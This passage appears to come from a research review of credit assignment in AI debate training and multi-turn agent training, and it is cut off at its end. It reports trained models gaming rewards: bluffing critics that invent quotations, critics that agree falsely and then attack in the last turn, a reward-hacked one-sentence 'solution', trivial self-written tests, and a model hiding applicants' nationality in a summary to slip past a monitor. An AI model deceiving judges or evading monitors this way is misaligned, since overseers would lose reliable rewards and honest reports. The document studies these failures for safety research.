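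Scoring every turn also gives a debater more chances to fool the judge. If a debater could fool the judge on 5% of turns, and the errors were independent, it would succeed at least once in about 40% of ten-turn debates. Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that favours confident language will probably favour it every time, which makes the weakness easier for a debater to learn to exploit.

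A model trained only on step scores can learn to raise them without getting better at solving problems. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME competition problems, using only the scores of a process reward model. With the Skywork reward model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never rose above about 4%. With a reward model from the Qwen family, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had settled on a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors.

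Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score with Skywork and the lowest step score with Qwen. Neither run added up its step scores, so the weakness in these runs was in the scoring itself. They also reworded the Skywork-trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The original model averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for about 43% of the gain.

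This was a severe test, because such a small model can solve hardly any AIME problems and had little chance of earning its reward honestly. Tiwari and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on correct final answers, which might have learned just as little. In a debate, a critic could point out that the solution is empty, but if the trainer rewards the solution before the critique, the objection can't affect that reward.

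### What critics learned from final verdicts

A trainer would probably use the same judge for turn scores as for verdicts, so the tricks that critics have already found matter here.

In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were wrong. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or said they did not amount to a proof. In four-turn debates, it also learned to tell the judge at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

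With the weaker Llama judge, the share of correct rulings in these four-turn debates fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger Qwen judge. Wells and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the rules of their game, which always reward the critic for persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and give the critic the last word.

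Word limits stopped Kenton and colleagues' critic from winning through length alone, but they did not make it reliably acknowledge correct solutions. One version of the prompt told it to confirm such solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did later, since conceding earned little reward. It looked for steps the proposer had really skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

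When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the judge was easy to sway and the critic came to rely mostly on bluffing. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals.

These failures count against final verdicts too. Both teams rewarded critics only at the end of the debate, and the critics still learned to exploit the judge. Waiting for the verdict keeps a debater from being rewarded for a lead it later loses, but it doesn't help when the judge is still wrong at the end.

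Scoring each turn by how much it changes the judge's confidence in the critic might even discourage one of the tricks. If the false agreement lowers that confidence from 0.3 to 0.1, it scores −0.2. But the closing attack would then score +0.7 for raising the confidence to 0.8, while an attack starting from 0.3 would have scored only +0.5.

The case against early scores is clearer for bluffs. Adding a rebuttal made the weakened judge's rulings more reliable, although the proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations. A critic whose bluff is exposed by the rebuttal loses its reward under a final verdict, but keeps it if the trainer scores the critique before the proposer replies.

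### An attempt to train on scored subclaims

Guan and Hou trained models with a separate score for each part of an argument. They used prover-estimator debate to test proposed answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Stronger commercial models supplied the correct labels, with a majority vote over several checks at the last level of each debate.

The prover and estimator began as separate copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The estimator's score on a subclaim was

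$$-(y-p)^2$$

where $p$ is its stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. This is the Brier score with the sign reversed, and it rewards well-calibrated probabilities. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Guan and Hou ran three debates per claim in each iteration. They updated the estimator every iteration but the prover only every fifth, so 100 iterations included at most 20 prover updates. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 without a clear upward trend, and its calibration remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its behaviour had changed, stayed almost flat.

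Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives led to degenerate strategies, in which agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Their results give little support for the claim about exploitation, because the prover barely moved from its starting point and so had hardly learned any strategy. They suggest that a frozen prover would have behaved much the same.

An example from a larger 3-billion-parameter model shows uninformative play. The subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level. Answering 0.5 is safe for an estimator with no information, because the penalty is 0.25 whether the subclaim is true or false. But answers near 0.5 could equally be a sensible response to incoherent subclaims, so the example does not show that the scoring rule failed.

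The experiment was also too small to support a strong conclusion. Three debates give a noisy comparison, and shallow debates leave little room for the hidden errors that the protocol is meant to handle. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw no clear improvement, but the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete only 120 iterations. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, though they list model size and computing power among the likely causes.

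The write-up also shows signs of carelessness. The abstract describes an analysis of the models' internal representations that is missing from the results. The reference list attributes *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to Michael, Shlegeris and Perez, but Michael wrote it with Mahdi, Rein and others. These mistakes do not invalidate the measurements, but they are a reason to replicate the experiment. For now, it mainly shows how hard it is to get small models to learn this protocol at all.

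### Changing the payments or the rules

The safest way to avoid the distortions in these examples is to use the judge's scores only as a baseline subtracted from the final verdict. If the confidence in the second example lasts until the verdict, the preparatory question gets $0.8 - 0.3 = +0.5$ and the showy claim gets $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so the question scores higher, as it should. A debater who fools the judge halfway through gains nothing from it unless the effect lasts to the end. Spurious critiques need a different remedy, because a critic that fools the judge at the end still earns the full reward.

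Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. The size would matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic wins 10% of debates about correct solutions if it concedes and 40% if it bluffs, and that the judge recognises half of its bluffs as spurious. A penalty of $c$ makes conceding the better choice when

$$0.4 - 0.5c < 0.1$$

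so $c$ must be larger than 0.6. If the judge catches only one bluff in five, $c$ must be larger than 1.5. At that level, a judge who wrongly condemns one true refutation in five takes an average of 0.3 from an honest critic.

The penalty therefore works best with a judge who can already recognise bad critiques. It also changes the game, so the designer would need a new argument that honesty is the best strategy. If the proposer receives the penalty as a reward, the proposer gains by denouncing sound critiques. If nobody receives it, the game is no longer zero-sum.

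Wells and colleagues also suggest having both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. The critic could no longer read the proposer's closing before writing its own, and the judge would finish with a statement from each side. But the proposer couldn't see the critic's closing either, so an attack saved for the end would still go unanswered. The judge might also have to disregard new accusations in closing statements, which a weak judge may not manage. Simultaneous statements would also make turn scores harder to use, because the judge reads both before giving a new opinion, and the change in opinion can't be assigned to either one.

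Wells and colleagues are themselves unsure whether such changes will produce a robust protocol or whether critics will keep finding new tricks.

### Approval without waiting for the outcome

There is also a safety argument in favour of rewarding each step, and it comes from concern about exploitation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that rewarding a model for final outcomes encourages it to spread an exploit over several steps that a supervisor can't recognise as a plan. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to choose each action $a$ as

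$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is a supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward for the action. The model can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the supervisor expects to help.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that almost any code would pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards but stopped the reward for the code from influencing the choice of tests. The model then earned a lower measured reward but wrote better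 code. This pattern held over ten random seeds.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, although nationality helped predict the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, while MONA did not. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions, and the model still learned to hide the nationality under ordinary training instead of stating it openly. The monitor's score therefore had little influence on the outcome, and MONA helped in this task mainly by cutting off the later reward.

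The critic's pattern of agreeing first and attacking last is a multi-step exploit of this kind, because the agreement is useful only as preparation for the attack. If the judge rewarded each turn on its merits, regardless of the later verdict, the critic would have no incentive to agree with a solution it would later attack.

This is different from rewarding a turn according to the change in the judge's confidence. The approving judge would ask whether the question about line 7 is likely to help settle the debate, and could reward it even though it briefly makes the critic look weak. But the judge must be able to see the point of the question in advance.

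The approval must also not depend on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative in which a frozen model completed the loan task and its result determined the approval for the summary. The hidden signals returned, because the summary could steer the frozen model. Replaying a debate from a turn has the same weakness. A verdict predictor has it less directly, because if false agreement has often led to victory, the predictor will learn to value it highly. The turn rewards that follow the verdict most closely therefore lose MONA's protection.

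MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into a single step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Padding, invented quotations and spurious critiques fit into one turn, and a judge who falls for them would approve them. Training debaters on approval alone would also require a new argument for why they would be honest.

Farquhar and colleagues also expect the method to reduce performance, and do not recommend it for current systems. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder and a supervisor would not have approved. In a debate with a weak judge, approval in advance could likewise exclude refutations whose value the judge would understand only after hearing the rest of the argument.

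## Whether refutations change the judge's verdict

If a refutation doesn't affect the verdict, no method of dividing the verdict's reward among the turns can credit it. Only a judge who scores each turn on its own merits could reward it.

Experiments on whether refutations change the judge's verdict seem to conflict, partly because they test different turns. A critic's first reply to a solution can change the verdict a lot. Later rebuttals usually change it much less, though they may help when the judge is weak.

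### Two sides that never reply to each other

Arnesen and colleagues compared their debates with what they call double consultancy, in which two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both sets together. If debate does better, the most likely reason is that debaters can respond to each other's arguments.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
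| One side's speeches | 68% |
| Each side's speeches separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Both sides' speeches together, written without seeing the opponent's | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beats one-sided argument by 9 percentage points, but 7 of those points appear even when no speaker replies to another. The other 2 may not come from refutation either. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that training without an opponent taught the consultants to exploit the judge. The debaters and consultants also quoted differently. The fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the model they started from, while the consultants quoted less as training went on, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches was repeated from their first. So the judge had more evidence to read in a debate, whether or not the debaters refuted anything.

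Debate and double consultancy scored almost the same (82.5% and 82.2%) on questions that the starting model answered correctly. On the harder questions, debate scored 65.7% and double consultancy 62.0%. Refutation should help most on these questions, but the difference in training could also explain the gap.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model for debates in which each debater spoke once and could not reply to the other. The judge was as accurate on these as on two-turn debates. Two earlier debate studies they cite also found no gain from three rounds over one.

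Either the debaters refute badly or the judge ignores good refutations, and these results can't show which. One published transcript suggests that the debaters are at least partly at fault. They are debating why a family in a story is travelling, and each begins its second turn by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation. A judge who can't read the story has little reason to believe one accusation over the other.

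Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether individual verdicts change. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time both with and without the second turns. The second turns could still have corrected all of the 23% of verdicts that were wrong and made another 23% wrong, changing 46% of verdicts in total. A trainer needs to know about those changes because each debater's reward comes from the verdict in its own debate.

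### The first critique and the later speeches

Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts case by case. A stronger model solved programming problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct after reading either two rounds of speeches or only the solution and the critic's first message.

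Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the short and full versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The later speeches therefore changed at most about 6% of verdicts, and some of those changes may only reflect the judge's inconsistency.

In the three pairings, judges scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, with false acceptances falling by 7.3 to 10.0 points. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. One of the 14.0-point gains shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

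A first message that exposes an error in the solution is already a refutation, so these results are evidence that refutations change the judge's verdict, but evidence against later rebuttals changing it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a programming problem in which a critic's refutation changed the judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The proposer's program rejected a request only if $s < n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. Without a critic, the judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic gave the correct minimum and a counterexample, $n=3$ and $s=3$, which the program does not reject even though the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

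If debates in training behaved the same way, the critique in turn 2 of the four-turn example would deserve nearly all the critic's credit, and the closing statement almost none. Elasky and colleagues warn against assuming this, because they tested untrained debaters and did not use the verdicts for training. Current models may not know how to use the later rounds, and training might teach them. Later speeches could also make the training data more varied.

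Debaters can also learn from verdicts when rebuttals have no effect on average. If sound rebuttals raise a debater's chance of winning by 0.05 and unsound ones lower it by the same amount, adding rebuttals may change nothing overall. Training can still reinforce sound rebuttals because debaters who make them win more often than those who make unsound ones, but it would take many debates because the difference is so small.

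### Where a rebuttal helped

Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that a later turn can matter. They expected a judge that couldn't solve the problems alone to depend more on what the debaters wrote, so they used their weakened judge to compare training with and without the proposer's rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the judge's rulings kept tracking the right answers for longer, and the proposer's solutions were more accurate, coming close to the accuracy achieved with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal didn't help in preliminary runs with the standard judge, which they attribute to that judge already being robust.

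This comparison is between whole training runs, so the rebuttal could have helped by changing the judge's verdicts directly or by changing what the debaters learned to write in earlier turns. Kenton and colleagues found the first two turns similar in both versions, while the judge seemed to focus more on mathematical detail when it had a rebuttal to read. This suggests a direct effect on the judge, but the evidence is an impression from reading transcripts, not a measurement.

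However, later speeches don't always help a weak judge. In the two pairings where debate did not help Elasky and colleagues' judges, the full debate did no better than the short one. The critics there were no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions, so they had little to add in extra rounds. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, by contrast, was reading speeches by a model that was better at the problems than the judge was.

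### When the judge does not act on a refutation

A true refutation can also fail because the judge doesn't check it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had done their own checking. In the three pairings where debate helped, these judges had done so in at least 91% of the reviewed cases with a critic. When gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. The judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

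In one of these debates, the critic correctly objected that a program failed for $n=0$. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled $n=0$ as a special case, though the program contained no such case, and confidently rejected the objection. The critic would have lost the debate, so rewarding the critic based on the verdict would have discouraged the kind of objection that training is supposed to encourage.

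Kenton and colleagues looked at the same difficulty from the critic's side. They noticed that the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in their main experiment, and wanted to know whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They therefore trained critics on solutions from a frozen model, using the known correct answers in two ways:

1. In the first version, the critic earned its reward by correctly classifying the solution as right or wrong.
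2. In the second, the critic earned its reward when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading its message.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues caution that the two rewards are not directly comparable, and convincing the judge is harder than ordinary criticism because the critic must also persuade the judge to accept correct solutions.

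Poor credit assignment between turns can't explain the slow progress, because the critic was the only debater in training and its message was the only turn to credit. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether the cause was noise in the judge's verdicts or the judge's tendency to stick to its first impression, and the two need different remedies. For example, a true refutation might raise the critic's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8 with a judge that takes it into account. If the judge instead sticks to its first impression three times out of four, and that impression favours the critic 40% of the time with or without a true refutation, the increase shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Detecting an increase a quarter as large takes about sixteen times as many debates. Having the judge vote more times on each transcript reduces the noise but doesn't restore the larger increase.

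The question put to the judge can have a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on the final answer, so it might have to solve the problem itself even after the critic had proved a step false. Elasky and colleagues encountered this problem in pilot debates about mathematics, where models often reached correct answers through illogical steps. This happened even on olympiad problems released in the last few months. They now think it would be better to grade solutions against a list of specific requirements, so that an error in one step could count against the solution.

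### People and AI models as judges

Every training run described so far used an AI judge, while the original proposal called for a human one. Human and AI judges may respond to debates quite differently, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found when they tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, with one true and one false in each pair. In one pair, the statements were that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it had only paid for research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement over three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

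The study included 507 people in five conditions, with 92 in the basic debate condition. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 chose the true statement. Afterwards, 53 did, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% ($p = 0.028$ after correction for multiple comparisons). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and only four switched the other way.

Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who defended either the true or the false statement. More of them changed their minds, but 18 gave up the true statement and 16 gave up the false one, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. People changed their minds even without an opponent present, but when there was one, they switched from the false statement to the true one much more often than the reverse.

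The human result is encouraging but uncertain. Accuracy was 57.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the debate group had started well below the consultancy group. Afterward, the two groups were about 9 points apart, with a standard error of nearly 8, so chance could account for the gap. Carro and colleagues also had no condition in which people read both sides without replies, so the benefit may have come from seeing two cases side by side, as most of the benefit did in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues.

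AI judges that started without any assigned belief gave mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

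The paper's title overstates these figures, since debate helped GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues point out that the AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training data. The AI judges started with high accuracy and had little to gain from a debate, while the people had much more to learn.

Gemma's result is more worrying for training than the flat results. Its accuracy fell by almost 25 points, so the debates must have changed about a quarter of its verdicts or more. Gemma responds to what debaters write, but the debates mislead it more often than they help. Any method that accurately divides credit for its verdicts among the turns would reward the turns that misled it.

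Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start with a true or false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the false belief chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards, while those with the true belief improved slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate seems to have pushed both groups further towards the belief they had been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved overall from 50.3% to 60.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges to answer from their assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief might just have been following the first instruction.

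Carro and colleagues conclude that their results raise concerns about fully automated training. But they did not train any debaters, and Kenton and colleagues' judge stayed reliable through much of a long training run in mathematics. So AI verdicts can be good enough to train on, but a developer would have to check this for its own judge and subject. Replacing the AI judge with people would be difficult, because a single training step in the runs by Wells and colleagues needed about as many judgements as Carro and colleagues collected from people in their whole study, after exclusions.

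### Judging an edited transcript

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single refutation. Arnesen et al. changed whether debaters could see each other, Elasky et al. removed whole rounds, Kenton et al. changed the training run, and Carro et al. compared opinions before and after an entire debate. The star-shaped tree comes closest, but its judge saw either everything the critic wrote or none of it.

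A direct test would keep the rest of the transcript and change only the refutation:

1. Take a finished debate in which the critic correctly names a false step.
2. Replace that critique with one of the same length and tone that misses the error.
3. Have the same judge read both versions several times, without seeing its earlier verdicts.
4. Compare how often it sides with the critic.

Replacing the critique is better than deleting it, because a missing turn can make the critic look weak. The researchers must also edit later turns that repeat the point. If the critic names line 7 again in its closing statement, changing turn 2 alone may not change the verdict, and the refutation will look useless when it was only redundant. It is simplest to start with debates in which the critique comes last.

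The edited transcript shows only how the judge responds to the refutation itself, while a replay also includes everything the refutation leads the debaters to write later. Researchers who suspect that the judge is ignoring the refutation need to know its direct effect on the verdict.

A single debate would give a very noisy estimate. With eight win-or-loss votes on each version, the difference in win rate has a standard error of up to 0.25. Averaging over 100 debates cuts this to at most 0.025, so an average effect of 0.1 would be clear. This requires 1,600 readings by the judge and no training.

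The researchers should run the same test on correct solutions, comparing an invented error with a vague critique. Two judges might give these results, with each figure showing how often the judge sides with the critic:

| Solution | Critique | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a false step | Names the step | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Has a false step | Misses the step | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct | Invents an error | 0.3 | 0.7 |
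| Correct | Vague | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A true refutation gains the critic 0.4 with either judge. An invented error gains it 0.1 with the first judge and 0.4 with the second. Training with the second judge would therefore reward inventing errors as strongly as finding real ones, even though that judge's verdicts clearly depend on refutations.

Researchers could repeat the test on transcripts from early and late in a training run. If true refutations affect the verdict less over time while the critic keeps writing them, the debaters may have learned to distract the judge.

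## Whether finer credit helps in other multi-turn training

Training agents to search the web, update databases or write code raises the same credit problem as training debaters. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that these agents' attempts usually last from 10 to more than 100 turns, after which they typically receive a single score for success or failure. Researchers have compared ways of dividing that score among the turns while keeping the model and tasks the same, but nobody seems to have made this comparison for debate.

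Finer credit has already been studied in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) worked on feedback for the individual steps of a solution, not just its final answer. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out the usual drawbacks: someone must label the steps, or a model must score them, and a trained model's scores may stop tracking whether the answer is right. Later researchers replaced the labels with estimates, for example by completing a solution many times from each step, or by measuring how much a step changes the chance of a correct answer. Others have since applied similar ideas to agents' turns.

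### Paying a search agent for getting closer to the answer

TRACE trains agents to answer research questions that require following a chain of documents. On each turn, the agent can call a tool to search, open a page or find text within a page, with a limit of 60 calls per question. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the known correct answer given the transcript so far.

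Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls. The remaining gap, and the credit for the call that changes it, are

$$d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1, \qquad \delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Because of the logarithm, progress near the answer counts for more. Moving $-\bar\ell$ from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41, while moving it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02.

These credits cancel over an attempt, as in potential-based shaping, so useless extra searches can't increase the total. But a search often returns only links, and the answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one of them. TRACE therefore credits each call with a weighted average of its own change and the next two, which gives up the exact cancellation. The last few calls also receive a share of the final result. The combined advantage for a call is

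$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + 0.2\, r^{\text{turn}}$$

where $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage, the same for every turn.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. The corresponding scores for a 30-billion-parameter model were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Across four benchmarks, TRACE scored an average of 4.5 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 5.6 points higher with the larger one.

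The settings mattered about as much as the method. Looking too many calls ahead cut the smaller model's score to 28.9%, below GRPO's score, and giving the turn rewards too much weight cut it to 31.1%. These comparisons come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

TRACE could be helping by crediting the right calls, or simply by learning from questions on which all eight attempts fail, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. Tao and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately.

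### Predicting the outcome before each turn

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not need a known answer during the attempt. It trains a value predictor, like the verdict predictor proposed for debate, on the rewards that agents receive. The predictor estimates value before each turn and before each token. Comparing these estimates with later events gives an advantage for each whole turn and for each token.

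VETTA then combines the two:

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{token}}_k}\right)$$

The turn advantage sets the average credit for a turn, and the token advantages redistribute it within the turn. Suppose a critique has a turn advantage of +0.4 and three equally long sentences with token advantages of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the sentences get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. In a debate, this could give the sentence that names line 7 more credit than the padding around it. None of the debate experiments has tried this.

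Chen and colleagues tested VETTA on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and science tasks (ScienceWorld). The Sokoban model had 3 billion parameters and the others had 7 billion. Turn-PPO, one of the baselines, predicts values only for whole turns.

| Task | GRPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| Sokoban, sparse reward | 28.7% | 78.1% | 84.9% |
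| ScienceWorld | 38.1% | 50.7% | 52.2% |

On WebShop, VETTA reached 76.0%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO and 74.8% for a predictor that works only on tokens.

Turn-PPO already achieves most of the improvement over GRPO in the table, so predicting outcomes turn by turn seems more important than dividing credit within a turn. The way the two advantages are combined also matters. With a smaller model on WebShop, simply adding them gave 55.0% success, while VETTA's formula gave 72.8%.

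The evidence has several weaknesses. The reported spreads come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, not from repeated training runs, and the GRPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop come from an earlier paper. Xu and colleagues had reached more than 80% on ScienceWorld with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model. Their set-up may differ too much for a direct comparison, but a GRPO baseline of 38.1% could leave room for improvements unrelated to credit assignment.

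A predictor with only 2 of the original 28 layers did better than one with all 28, and used about 87% less computing time on ALFWorld and 91% less on WebShop. This finding may be useful for debate.

Another method, GiGPO, assigns credit to each turn without a predictor by comparing the outcomes of different actions taken in the same state. On ALFWorld it reached 90.2%, well above GRPO. But in the search experiments by Tao and colleagues, it averaged three points below GRPO with both models, perhaps because searches seldom return to exactly the same state. Debate transcripts would also hardly ever repeat after the opening turn, unless the trainer replayed them.

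### The same reward on different turns

If finer credit works by finding the important turns, rewarding those turns should work better than rewarding random ones. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested this with a retail assistant that changes orders in a database. For each random seed, they collected one batch of attempts, trained several copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model on it, and compared the copies after a single policy update. Because the copies shared a batch, differences in training data could not affect the comparison.

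One copy learned from a pass-or-fail reward. The others learned from the share of required database changes that the agent had made, and differed only in how they divided the resulting advantage:

| Reward | Turns credited | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail | All turns equally | 0.484 |
| Partial progress | All turns equally | 0.563 |
| Partial progress | Turns where the database improved | 0.510 |
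| Partial progress | Random turns | 0.513 |

The score is the share of required changes the agent made correctly. The random-turn figure comes from four seeds and the others from five.

On every seed, giving credit to the turns where the database improved did worse than giving all turns equal credit. Equal credit also led to more completed tasks, 40.3% against 34.0%.

The random-turn copy, which is the shuffled-credit control, keeps each attempt's large and small credits but moves them to random turns. This removes the information about where progress occurred. If that information were useful, shuffling should make training worse. Shuffling made no clear difference, although with four seeds a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

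#### Equal credit and the pass-or-fail reward

The pass-or-fail copy also gave every turn equal credit, so its poor result is not evidence against sharing a final reward. The difference is in the reward. When every attempt at a task fails, a pass-or-fail reward is the same for all of them, and training has nothing to learn from. A partial-progress reward still scores an attempt that made half the changes above one that made none. Rewards differed within about 65% of groups under pass or fail, compared with 90% under partial progress.

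A reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the benefit, so the reward had to distinguish some failures from others but did not have to be finely graded.

Zhou and colleagues call the pass-or-fail reward harmful because it left the agent worse than before on four seeds out of five. If training had no effect, at least four declines would occur about 19% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two equally spread rewards is stronger, with an average difference of 0.079 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149. So partial progress was probably the better reward, but it is less certain that the pass-or-fail reward made the agent worse.

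#### Why crediting the visible progress failed

To exchange a product, the agent has to find the customer, retrieve the order, look up the replacement and then write the change. Only the last action alters the database. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress came in one turn, although success needed five to eight calls. Crediting visible progress therefore rewarded the final change and gave no credit to the searches that made it possible.

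Zhou and colleagues call this a failure of coverage. If the checker can confirm $k$ of the $C$ turns that a task needs, they measure its coverage as

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

For the retail tasks, this is between 1/8 and 1/5. In an artificial task where the correct actions were known, rewarding only the turns the checker could confirm worked better than crediting all turns equally once $V_d$ exceeded about 0.8. The threshold was between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of four to ten turns.

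The same pattern appeared on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions. Its checker runs after every turn but can confirm only about 40% of the chain, because many calls just retrieve information. Crediting the confirmed turns lowered success by 3.6 points compared with equal credit, and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4.

These comparisons also changed the total amount of credit. Equal credit gives the full advantage to every turn, whereas the concentrated versions divide one advantage among a few turns. Zhou and colleagues separated the two effects with another model, ToolACE-2-8B, on 20 seeds. Holding total credit fixed, they found these differences in success from spreading it over all turns:

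| Turns credited | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One | −4.8 |
| About three, chosen by the checker | −1.7 |
| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 |
| All tool calls | +1.0 |

Giving every turn the full advantage added another 3.3 points. Crediting a single turn therefore did worse partly because fewer turns received credit and partly because the total credit was smaller.

Coverage explains the random-turn result less well. With the total credit fixed, crediting turns at random adds noise but gives the same average update as equal credit, for the same reason as in replays from one random turn. The loss of only 0.3 points in the table fits this. The study therefore gives no reason to avoid such replays in debate, though always crediting the same visible turn is risky.

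The results also don't rule out that TRACE's turn-level credit helps. Its reference model can credit a search that uncovers useful evidence without changing the database, and TRACE still gives every turn the outcome advantage. A control that shuffles the credit across turns would show whether TRACE benefits from crediting the right turns or only from having a reward that varies when every attempt fails.

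Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues credited each turn with the progress made from that turn onwards. On BFCL, this did at least as well as spreading the same total evenly across turns, and better than crediting only the turns the checker could confirm. The experiment used only five seeds, but it supports crediting a debate turn with the final verdict minus the judge's earlier confidence, rather than with only the change in confidence during that turn.

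### What agents learn from the final result

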